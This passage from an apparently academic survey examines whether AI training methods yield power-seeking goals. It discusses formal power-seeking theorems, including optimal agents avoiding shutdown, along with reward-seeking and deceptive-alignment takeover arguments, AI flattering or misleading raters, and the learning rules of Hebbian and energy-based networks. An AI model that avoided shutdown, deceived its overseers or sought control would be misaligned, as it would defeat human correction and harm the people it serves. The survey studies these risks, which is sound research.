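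Real choices are rarely that simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four outcomes. A "veto" position lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A "boost" position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect (utility 1) and one worthless (utility 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose, because the choice can depend on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

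The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every utility function ranks this power above almost anything else. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting what an AI will do if it has a good chance of total control than if it is one among many rivals and a bid for power would be very risky.

Dmitri Gallow's work on the same question reaches a weaker result. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close options, for instance by leaving the agent fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his own results still have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that would gain lotteries in every direction will accept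 a small risk of a bad outcome to get them.

Neither result shows that an agent would take power from people. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anything the others suggest, each has absolute power over the toppings in Tarsney's sense. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney leaves studying those cases formally to later work.

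### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known formal result. It uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is in one of finitely many states, each state has a reward, and each action determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states.

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a room with three doors, each leading to a different end state. The reward of every state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, only the rewards of the end states matter. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4.

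Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the most discounted reward an agent can expect to collect from *s* onward, *R*(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and the average runs over randomly drawn reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the one reward that the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. In the left end state, the agent collects the same random reward forever, so the state's power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. In the room, it can choose the best of three, so the room's power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

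The theorem does not depend on uniform draws. If a reward function gives the four end states different values, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, those values can be arranged in 24 ways. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in the other 18. Roughly, Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, after relabelling states, then at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit. In such an environment, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

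The agent's tendency to go right disappears if it doesn't look ahead. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the two states it could enter next, the left end state and the room. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent goes right half the time.

It is also not true by definition that optimal policies seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an environment where going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because power measures how much reward the agent could get on average, whereas the probability that an action is optimal does not depend on how much better it is than the alternative.

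Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the designers replace a single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each state, it might count sheep. With ten such states on the left of the fork and three end states on the right, random rewards would favour Dreamland 10 times in 13. If the count is a good guide to what agents will do, designers can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. But a sensible agent might regard the Dreamland states as much the same, in which case the count is also a poor reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown. Thorstad leans toward the second answer, which seems more plausible.

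He also questions what permutations can tell us about an actual agent. If someone prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her, we can describe an agent with those two values swapped, but this doesn't show that a slightly different upbringing would have made the person a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options doesn't make that outcome more likely. Training doesn't pick at random from the permutations of a reward function either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

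The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite environments. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture. The theorem gives a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. But developers usually know something about the goals they trained for, and how useful that knowledge is depends on how training works.

### Retargetable decision procedures

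*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that these concerns may also apply to a system that doesn't maximize expected utility. The result depends on whether changing a setting of the decision procedure, such as the reward function, would redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Let *θ* be the setting, let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes, and let *f*(*A* | *θ*) be the probability that the procedure ends in *A*. The *orbit* of *θ* is the set of its allowed permutations, like the 24 arrangements of rewards at the fork. Call a setting "*A*-leaning" if it makes *A* more likely than *B*. The procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B* if, for each *θ*, there are *n* permutations *φ*₁, …, *φₙ* that meet three conditions for every *A*-leaning setting *θ*′ in the orbit:

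1. Every permutation reverses the lean, so that *f*(*B* | *φᵢθ*′) > *f*(*A* | *φᵢθ*′) for each *i*.
2. Every *φᵢθ*′ is an allowed setting.
3. Different permutations never give the same result. If *i* ≠ *j*, then *φᵢθ*′ ≠ *φⱼθ*″ for every *A*-leaning setting *θ*″ in the orbit.

When these conditions hold, at least *n* times as many settings in each orbit make *B* more likely than *A* as make *A* more likely than *B*. This follows by counting, because each setting that favors *A* yields *n* settings that favor *B*, and no two settings that favor *A* yield the same one.

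At the fork, each of the three permutations swaps the left end state's reward with that of a different end state on the right. If the left reward is the highest, each swap moves it to a different end state on the right. The agent is therefore 3-fold retargetable, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. An agent that picked the end state with the lowest reward would also be 3-fold retargetable, by the same swaps. An agent that always goes left would not be retargetable, because changing the rewards doesn't change its choice.

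Some procedures meet the condition without seeking anything. One that picks an end state at random ends up on the right with probability 3/4 under every setting, so it meets the condition automatically because it has no left-leaning settings to reverse. Turner and Tadepalli compare a procedure of this kind to driving to a random destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Getting to the destination takes skill, but the destination isn't chosen out of a preference for power. The theorem therefore describes where procedures tend to end up across their settings, and doesn't establish that any one of them would work around an obstacle to get there.

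It also matters whether the setting redirects a procedure's first action or its later outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can begin with any of five actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at once. A procedure that is retargetable only over first actions will pick one of the other four under most settings, and the player will die. A procedure that is retargetable over later outcomes, such as which room the player reaches, will climb down under most settings, because the player can reach many more outcomes if it survives.

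Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, never learned to leave the game's first room, so no change of reward could send it elsewhere. If a better method could explore further but its agent stayed in the first room because keys earn more than swords, swapping the two rewards would send the agent out for a sword. The ability to train a system for many different tasks makes a method both useful and retargetable, so retargetability is hard to give up. But the count still gives every permutation equal weight, so Thorstad's point about the old lady also applies here. Turner and Tadepalli analyzed planning and reinforcement learning, and suggest only that the theorem might somehow extend to training other kinds of networks.

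### From training objective to goal

Turner argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a system trained to maximize reward need not have reward as its goal. In Turner and Tadepalli's summary, reward supplies gradients that change the network and how it generalizes, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

The update rule shows why. In REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method, the policy *π* takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*. The parameters then change by

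Δ*θ* = *αR*∇log *π*(*a* | *s*),

where *α* sets the step size and the gradient points in the direction that makes *a* more likely. The reward only determines how far the parameters move. A reward of 2 moves them twice as far as a reward of 1, and the network that chooses the actions may never receive the number as an input. A robot that earns reward for cleaning might come to pursue clean rooms, or the motions of vacuuming, or the approval of whoever is watching. If it never tampered with its reward counter during training, no update ever made tampering more likely. (The point is much weaker for a program that plans while it runs by searching for actions with high predicted reward, because predicted reward is exactly what that search maximizes.)

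Experiments have produced agents whose goals differ from the training objective. Thorstad cites one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and in new environments it kept chopping as fast as it could until it had deforested them. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. Fourie (2025) writes in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that it differs from other failures to generalize because the model remains competent instead of acting randomly. These examples support Turner's point, but an unintended goal can be as dangerous as a desire for reward. Thorstad notes that many of the examples come from very simple systems.

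Ajeya Cotra has argued that training could produce a system that pursues reward. As *Two Tales of AI Takeover* recounts the argument, human raters make predictable mistakes, so they will sometimes reward a pleasing falsehood over an honest answer. A system that works out what the raters will reward therefore scores higher than one that is simply honest, and training favours it. After deployment, it might take control to secure more reward. The essay objects that reward in the training sense doesn't exist after training ends. The system would have a motive for takeover only if it extended the concept of reward to something in the outside world, such as a number in a particular data centre, and wanted that number to be high. A system that cared only about its reward in the current episode would score just as well in training and have no such motive. It might still flatter and mislead its users,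 which is a real but smaller problem.

Evan Hubinger's argument for *deceptive alignment* describes a different route to takeover. A deceptively aligned system has a long-term goal that its designers did not intend, and it behaves well in training only because that serves the goal. Hubinger argues that such systems are likely, partly because almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well for now, whereas very few goals amount to wanting what people want. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* answers with a parody by Quintin Pope. There are many ways for an image generator to draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before producing the picture the user asked for, but nobody concludes that image generators secretly draw llamas. The number of possible long-term goals is relevant only if we already have reason to expect the system to have one, and counting permutations of a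 reward function has the same weakness.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that both takeover stories require more than outcome-directed behaviour, which a language model can show whenever it pursues a user's request. They also require preferences that stay the same across contexts and extend beyond the training episode, and planning to satisfy them. The essay finds no convincing argument that training produces these by default. A system with a temporary goal would have some incentive to make it permanent, but this may be no stronger than most people's incentive to rob a badly guarded bank.

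That last reply is less reassuring for long tasks. If a user tells a system to keep a company profitable for years, the request gives the system a long-term goal even if it didn't acquire one in training.

### The premises to test

The arguments rely on five premises, and a system's way of learning could affect each of them:

1. **The system has preferences over outcomes.** They concern states of the world and remain stable for long enough to guide many actions. If it cares only about how it acts, it may lose nothing when someone runs a money pump.
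2. **It has a long horizon.** It gives weight to results well beyond its next action. The lean toward more options at the fork vanishes without this.
3. **It plans.** It chooses actions by predicting their consequences. A system that doesn't plan could still repeat power-seeking behaviour from its training, but would be much less likely to devise a new scheme.
4. **It is retargetable over outcomes.** Changing the reward, the data or the instructions could redirect it toward outcomes that require more power, and the settings that people really use are varied enough for the count of permutations to be informative.
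5. **Its goal tolerates catastrophe.** It would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a price for getting what it wants.

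## Hebbian learning

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. He did not specify the mechanism, writing only of "some growth process or metabolic change" (quoted in Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón, 2025, *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*). The proposal involves only the activity of the two connected cells, with no error, reward or goal. It therefore looks like a good candidate for a way of learning that can't be described as optimization, if any exists.

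The simplest mathematical version has one neuron with inputs *x*₁, …, *xₙ* and weights *w*₁, …, *wₙ*. Its output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*. After each input, every weight changes by

Δ*wᵢ* = *ηyxᵢ*,

where *η* is a small step size. The rule is *local*, because each update depends only on activity at the two ends of the connection.

### From Hebb's rule to Oja's

Averaged over many inputs, the change in the weights is *ηCw*, where *C* is the input correlation matrix, with the average of *xᵢxⱼ* in row *i* and column *j*. Because *C* is symmetric, *Cw* is the gradient of ½*wᵀCw*, which is half the neuron's average squared output. The plain rule therefore passes the symmetry test and, on average, performs gradient ascent on this quantity, although Hebb never proposed such an objective.

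This objective has no maximum. Suppose two inputs each average zero, have variance 2 and tend to rise and fall together, with their product averaging 1. Then *C* = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. A weight vector along (1, 1) grows at rate 3, since *C* triples it, and one along (1, −1) grows at rate 1. If the weights start at (1, 0) and *η* is 1, they reach about (11.4, 8.7) at time 1 and (205, 198) at time 2. Their direction approaches (1, 1), which is useful information about the inputs, but their size grows without limit.

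In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that shrinks the weights when the output is large:

Δ*wᵢ* = *η*(*yxᵢ* − *y*²*wᵢ*).

The average change is now *η*(*Cw* − (*wᵀCw*)*w*). At (1, 0), *Cw* is (2, 1) and *wᵀCw* is 2, so the weights move in the direction (2, 1) − 2(1, 0) = (0, 1). At (1, 1)/√2, *Cw* is 3*w* and *wᵀCw* is 3, so the two terms cancel and the weights stop. They also cancel at (1, −1)/√2, but any small push toward (1, 1) grows. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the length of *w* tends to 1 and that the only stable resting points are the first *principal component*, the direction along which the inputs vary most, and its negative. The output's variance is 2 at (1, 0), where the neuron uses only one input, and 3 at (1, 1)/√2, where the weights settle.

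Oja's rule fails the symmetry test. At (1, 0), raising the second weight changes the first weight's rate of change by −1 per unit, while raising the first changes the second's by +1. But among weight vectors of length 1, the rule's average update is the gradient of half the output variance. *Stochastic Approximation on Riemannian manifolds* (2017) computes a gradient on the unit sphere by taking the ordinary gradient and subtracting the part that points along *w*. Here the ordinary gradient is *Cw*, and the subtraction gives *Cw* − (*wᵀCw*)*w*, which is exactly Oja's average update. In two dimensions, if *w* is (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), the output variance is 2 + sin 2*θ*. The rule turns *w* at a rate of cos 2*θ*, half the slope of the variance, until *θ* reaches 45 degrees. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) extends this to related rules that find several principal components at once.

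Even away from the sphere, Oja's average update is *wᵀCw* times the negative gradient of ½*w*·*w* − ½log(*wᵀCw*), wherever *w* is not zero. So the update always points in the direction of steepest descent on that function, and the rule fails the test only because the factor *wᵀCw* varies with *w*. Statisticians had also been computing principal components for decades before Oja, so the objective can be defined without the rule. Oja's rule can therefore reasonably be counted as training-level optimization.

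### Objectives that fit other Hebbian rules

If every neuron in a layer followed Oja's rule, they would all learn the same component. One way to prevent this is to let the outputs inhibit each other. Pehlevan and colleagues derived such a network in 2015 from an objective called *similarity matching*, which compares every pair of inputs with the corresponding pair of outputs. For inputs *x* and *x*′ with outputs *y* and *y*′, the penalty is (*x*·*x*′ − *y*·*y*′)², which is small when similar inputs get similar outputs. The resulting updates are Hebbian for connections from the inputs and *anti-Hebbian* (opposite in sign) for the inhibitory connections between outputs.

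Real neurons communicate in brief spikes, and the order of the spikes matters. In *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a connection tends to strengthen if the input neuron fires just before the output neuron and to weaken if it fires just after. Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025), in *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, found a loss for one such rule. Their model has several input neurons and one output neuron. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that input *i* triggers the next output spike, which is proportional to its firing rate times its weight. For small steps, the probabilities follow noisy gradient descent on

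*L*(*p*) = −⅓(*p*₁³ + … + *pₙ*³) + ¼(*p*₁² + … + *pₙ*²)².

If three inputs have probabilities *pᵢ* of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, these change on average in proportion to +0.060, −0.024 and −0.036, so the largest grows and the other two shrink. Dexheimer and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the input that starts with the largest *pᵢ* ends up triggering practically every output spike.

The loss made this proof possible, but it would be misleading to say that the neuron seeks out the busiest input, because every outcome in which one input takes over is an equally good minimum of *L*. The busiest input wins when the starting weights are equal. But if the firing rates are 10 and 6 and the starting weights are 1 and 2, the slower input usually wins, because its rate times its weight is 12 and the other's is 10. It is also hard to see why anyone would want to minimize *L* if this rule didn't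 happen to do so.

Evidence about synapses is also ambiguous in the other direction, because error-driven learning can look Hebbian. Neural networks often train with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction *γ* at each step. Near the end of training the weights have almost stopped moving, so the rest of the update must on average cancel the shrinkage by adding *γW*, where *W* is the matrix of weights. Like a Hebbian update, this pushes the weights away from zero. *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) showed that the overlap between this part of the update and the average Hebbian update is *γ* times the layer's average squared output, which is always positive.

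They measured alignment on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In a small network trained by gradient descent on a regression task, alignment rose from −0.10 without weight decay to 0.59 with strong decay. It also rose from 0.00 to 0.50 when they replaced the error with the output of a random network, a signal useless for learning the task. Strong noise instead pushed updates in the anti-Hebbian direction. The effect was less regular in larger networks, where some layers looked anti-Hebbian even with strong decay. Neuroscientists who see Hebbian changes in a brain therefore can't conclude from them whether the brain is reducing some error.

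### Updates that are the gradient of nothing

A nerve cell usually either excites all the cells it connects to or inhibits all of them. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, showed that this can take a Hebbian network outside gradient descent altogether. In their model the neurons feed back into each other, *f* is the input from outside, and a diagonal matrix *D* has +1 for each excitatory neuron and −1 for each inhibitory one. With Hebbian updates and weight decay, the connection strengths *W* change approximately at the rate

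*ffᵀ* + *WDffᵀ* + *ffᵀDWᵀ* − *γW*.

The first and last terms are gradients, but the middle two are not if the outside input reaches both excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The similarity-matching network doesn't have this problem because its outside input doesn't reach the inhibitory neurons.

Could a network still learn something useful this way? To find out, Ninou and colleagues switched to a model that is easier to analyze but is not Hebbian in the original sense. A "student" network learns to match a "teacher" by gradient descent on the error, except that some of its weights move in exactly the wrong direction. They call this *curl descent*. In the smallest case, one input feeds one hidden neuron through weight *w*₁, and the hidden neuron feeds the output through *w*₂. The teacher multiplies its input by *s*, so the student is right whenever *w*₁*w*₂ = *s*. Gradient descent gives

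d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂) and d*w*₂/d*t* = *w*₁(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂).

Curl descent flips the second:

d*w*₁/d*t* = *w*₂(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂) and d*w*₂/d*t* = −*w*₁(*s* − *w*₁*w*₂).

The two cross-derivatives are now opposite instead of equal, so the updates are not the gradient of any function. They also leave *w*₁² + *w*₂² unchanged, so the weights move around a circle. If *s* is 1 and the weights start at (1.5, 1), their product first rises from 1.5 to 1.625, which increases the error, and then falls to 1 as the weights settle near (0.59, 1.71). Solutions are stable only where *w*₂ is larger than *w*₁ in absolute value. On a circle too small to contain any solution, such as the one through (0.5, 0.5), the weights keep circling forever. Ninou and colleagues point out that the natural-gradient theorem doesn't cover this case, because the loss keeps returning to earlier values.

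In large networks, whether the solutions are stable depends on which layer contains the flipped weights and on the *compression ratio*, the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden neurons. With flipped weights into the hidden layer, the solutions become unstable once the ratio exceeds about 0.3, so the network needs more than three hidden neurons per input. With flipped weights in the readout, the layer that produces the output, the solutions can remain stable only if at most half of that layer is flipped. These limits were calculated for infinitely wide networks, and simulations with 220 neurons agreed with them. Beyond the limits, flips in the hidden layer made the weights change chaotically and ruined performance, while flips in the readout often caused only a spike in the error before the network found another good solution.

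In a nonlinear network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, flipping just one of the 1,010 weights sped up learning, probably because a temporary rise in error can move the weights away from flat regions where gradient descent slows down. The advantage shrank as more readout weights were flipped but lasted until about half of them were. When the teacher's function was too complicated, both methods did poorly.

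These results show that effective learning doesn't have to follow a gradient, but not that it can work without an objective, since most of the student's weights were still adjusted to reduce an error that the researchers had defined. The networks were also small, with a single output.

### Performance on images

Hebbian networks do well on easy image tasks but fall behind on hard ones. In Loverich's *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026), each neuron belongs to a class, such as "cat". When the network misclassifies an image or is right by too small a margin, the learning rule strengthens active connections into neurons of the correct class and weakens those into neurons of the strongest wrong class. The network passes no errors backward between layers, and Loverich does not claim that the updates follow the gradient of any overall loss. The method reached 98.2% accuracy on handwritten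 digits and 80.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón's Hebbian network reached 75.2% on CIFAR-10, the same as an identical network trained with *backpropagation*, the standard way of computing gradients by passing errors backward. However, the Hebbian network's final classifier also used backpropagation.

The gap is clearer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on the same network. SoftHebb, a leading Hebbian method, reached 26% accuracy, and backpropagation reached 59%. The difficulty is not limited to Hebbian rules, since *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 25.7% for a different method that also avoids backpropagation through the whole network. Depth seems to be a large part of the problem.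 *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) found that strictly local Hebbian rules did not scale reliably to deeper networks.

Hua and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary backpropagation by letting a Hebbian rule set the size of each update and the sign of the backpropagated gradient set its direction. A 50-layer network trained this way reached 73%, against 76% for backpropagation. The Hebbian part mattered, because using the signs alone lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 63% in a 20-layer network. But the direction of every update still came from an ordinary loss. The Hebbian systems that come closest to the accuracy of standard deep learning on hard tasks are therefore also the ones that most clearly optimize an objective.

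### Adding a reward

A plain Hebbian rule changes connections regardless of whether the change is useful. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, use the example of a rat in a T-shaped maze. When the rat turns left at the junction, cells that represent the junction are active together with cells that represent turning left. Hebb's rule would strengthen the connection between them whether or not there was food on the left.

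*Three-factor rules* add a signal *M* that reaches many connections at once. In the brain, dopamine is the best-known candidate for this signal. Food arrives seconds after the turn, by which time the cells may have gone quiet, so each connection needs a temporary record of their joint activity, called an *eligibility trace*. If the trace is *e*, the weight changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = *Me*.

*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments that found eligibility traces in the striatum, cortex and hippocampus, so this part of the theory has direct physiological support.

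In many versions, *M* is the reward minus the average reward. Suppose the food is always on the left and gives a reward of 1, and the rat turns left half the time. The average reward is 0.5, so *M* is +0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn. The connection for turning left grows and the one for turning right shrinks. If there is food on both sides, *M* is always 0 and neither connection changes. In general, the average change in a connection is the covariance between reward and joint activity. Some three-factor rules are policy gradient methods, so adding *M* as a third factor can turn a Hebbian rule into training-level optimization of reward.

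This works only if the baseline is right. If a rat alternates between an easy task with an average reward of 0.9 and a hard one with an average of 0.1, a single running average settles near 0.5. Nearly everything the rat does then looks better than expected in the easy task and worse than expected in the hard one. Frémaux and Gerstner note that an animal in this position learns neither task unless it keeps a separate average for each.

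A single number is also a poor guide for a large network, because it doesn't indicate which connections deserve the credit. Atwi, Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network*, trained 512 simulated neurons to copy an expert controller for a walking robot. With a reward-modulated rule, whose third factor measured whether the copying error was lower than usual, the robot's survival rate in simulation was about 11%. That was worse than leaving the internal connections frozen and training only the output, which gave about 44%. A rule called e-prop, which keeps local traces but gives each neuron its own error signal, reached 100%, the same as backpropagation. (On the physical robot it managed 3 to 9 seconds of walking before every trial ended in a fall.)

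In *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026), the network produces its own third factor. A small control network receives the main network's activity and a signal for right or wrong, and outputs the number that scales the Hebbian updates. After seeing only neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking, such as A above B and B above C, the system could infer that A ranks above C. All its learning within a task is Hebbian, but gradient descent on an ordinary loss, over many earlier tasks, had set the fixed weights that determine the control signal. An observer who looked only at the learning rule would miss the objective used to train those weights.

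### Goals from local rules

A local learning rule can't by itself guarantee that a system won't pursue outcomes or plan at run time. Hebb's rule and Oja's don't refer to outcomes in the world, and even a three-factor rule refers only to activity at a connection and a broadcast signal. But brains appear to use rules of this kind, and people have preferences about the distant future, plan for it and work around obstacles. The expected-utility arguments may therefore still apply to a system trained this way.

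The example does not show that local rules are enough to produce goals. Natural selection shaped the brain's circuits and determined what triggers its reward signals, much as gradient descent set AutoHebb's fixed weights. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026) simulates this arrangement with agents that evolve over generations and learn by reward-modulated Hebbian updates during their lives. A Hebbian rule in a network without such a history might produce nothing like a person's goals. Brains may also use richer error signals than a single broadcast number, and the results of Koplow and colleagues mean that observing Hebbian changes at synapses can't show whether they do.

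What the trained network does also matters. Oja's neuron summarizes its inputs and takes no actions, so it has no preferences over outcomes, no horizon and no plans. Changing the data changes the direction it finds, but this retargets only the summary, not outcomes in the world. Adding a reward signal and a body that can move makes the system retargetable over outcomes. For example, putting food in the right-hand arm of a maze retrains a rat to go right.

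Even then, as with REINFORCE, the reward doesn't determine what the rat learns to pursue. A rat that learned to turn left may have acquired a habit of turning left or a desire for the food, and its behaviour looks the same either way while the food stays put. If someone blocks the left arm and opens a longer route to the same food, a rat with only the habit will be stuck, while one that wants the food and can plan will take the detour. Only the second rat has the outcome-directed behaviour that the risk arguments are about, and we can't tell from the learning rule alone which rat we have.

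Training with a loss leaves the same uncertainty about a network's goals, so Hebbian learning is neither safer nor more dangerous in this respect. But it can make unwanted behaviour harder to correct, because a plain Hebbian rule uses no reward or label that a developer could change. The developer can alter only the inputs, the wiring or the rule.

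## Energy-based models

Unlike a plain Hebbian rule, an energy-based model has an explicit criterion, the *energy function*, whose value is low when the parts of the system fit together well. To run the model, a user fixes the known parts, such as half of a photograph, and the model adjusts the other parts until the energy stops falling. The model is therefore designed to optimize at run time. It is less obvious whether the learning rule also optimizes something, and whether this search ever concerns anything outside the model.

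### Hopfield networks

The classic example is the network John Hopfield proposed in 1982 as a model of memory. Each unit *sᵢ* is +1 or −1, and each pair of units shares a weight. With three units the energy is

*E*(*s*) = −(*w*₁₂*s*₁*s*₂ + *w*₁₃*s*₁*s*₃ + *w*₂₃*s*₂*s*₃).

A positive weight lowers the energy when the two units it connects have the same value, and a negative weight lowers it when they differ. To store the pattern (1, 1, −1), a Hebbian rule sets each weight to the product of its two units' values, so *w*₁₂ = 1, *w*₁₃ = −1 and *w*₂₃ = −1. The stored pattern then has energy −3.

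Suppose the network starts from the corrupted pattern (1, −1, −1), which has energy 1. The units update one at a time, each taking the sign of its weighted input from the others, or keeping its value if that input is zero. The second unit's input is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so it flips to +1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3. The first and third units had inputs of zero in the corrupted state, so they would not have changed. Each flip lowers the energy by twice the size of the unit's input, and there are finitely many states, so the network eventually stops changing.

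The network may settle on a pattern it was never given. Reversing every sign leaves the products unchanged, so the mirror image (−1, −1, 1) also has energy −3 and is stored too.

The argument for stopping needs the weights to be symmetric. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2 (weight +1) while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1 (weight −1). If they start at (1, 1) and take turns, beginning with unit 2, the states run

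(1, 1) → (1, −1) → (−1, −1) → (−1, 1) → (1, 1)

and so on forever. An energy that fell at every flip would have to be lower at (1, 1) than at (1, 1), so there isn't one. Montanari and colleagues point out that networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, like those in the cortex, are always asymmetric. Some asymmetric networks do settle reliably, but nobody can assume that a brain circuit has an energy function just because it computes something.

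### Learning the landscape

Retrieving a memory changes the states of the units while the weights stay fixed. Learning changes the weights, usually much more slowly, which changes the energy function. A model can therefore descend an energy function whenever it runs, even if its learning rule does not descend any function.

The *Boltzmann machine* adds random noise to a Hopfield network, so that in the long run it visits each state with probability

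*p*(*s*) = exp(−*E*(*s*))/*Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(−*E*) over all states. Learning aims to raise the *log-likelihood*, the average of log *p* over the training examples. Since log *p* = −*E* − log *Z*, the derivative with respect to *wᵢⱼ* is the example's own *sᵢsⱼ* minus the average of *sᵢsⱼ* under the model. The learning rule follows this gradient:

Δ*wᵢⱼ* = *η*(⟨*sᵢsⱼ*⟩ with data − ⟨*sᵢsⱼ*⟩ without data).

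The first average is Hebbian. The second is anti-Hebbian and uses states that the network generates when it runs without data. Suppose two units agree in 90% of the training examples, so the average with data is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the weight between them starts at 0, the free-running units agree half the time and the average without data is 0, so the weight grows. It stops at about 1.10, where the free-running units also agree 90% of the time. This learning rule is gradient ascent on the log-likelihood of the data, an objective that statisticians used long before Boltzmann machines.

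The second average takes a lot of computation, because the network has to run until its state no longer depends on where it started. The usual shortcut, *contrastive divergence*, starts the network at a training example and runs it very briefly. In the common version, the network updates its hidden units (the ones that don't represent any part of the data), then the visible units, then the hidden units again. The learning rule uses the correlations in the resulting near-copy of the example instead of the long-run average.

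Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the contrastive divergence update is not the gradient of any function. Their proof covers binary restricted Boltzmann machines, whose only connections run between visible and hidden units. Tieleman had already answered the question in his master's thesis, *Some investigations into energy-based models* (2007). The 2010 paper also constructs a penalty on the weights that makes learning cycle forever, which would be impossible if the update and penalty together always lowered some quantity. The update does have a fixed point under a large class of penalties, but learning may not reach it.

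*Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (Omer and Michaeli, 2020) derives contrastive divergence as a contest with a classifier that labels sequences of the model's states as running forward or backward. This is consistent with the rule having no fixed objective. But *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (2025) treats the rule as noisy gradient ascent on the log-likelihood, with some extra bias and variance, and derives rates at which the parameters approach the best ones under certain assumptions. It seems fair to count contrastive divergence as training-level optimization in those cases, since people chose the objective first and adopted the shortcut because it roughly improved that objective.

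### Equilibrium propagation

A network that settles can also compute its own training gradient. *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) introduced a procedure for this:

1. Fix the input and let the network settle to a state *x*⁰ of low energy.
2. Add *β* times the loss to the energy, where *β* is a small number. The network settles again, at a state *x*ᵝ slightly closer to the right answer.
3. Compute how the original energy changes with each parameter at *x*ᵝ and at *x*⁰. Subtract the second value from the first and divide by *β*. The result approximates the gradient of the loss, so move the parameter a small step the opposite way.

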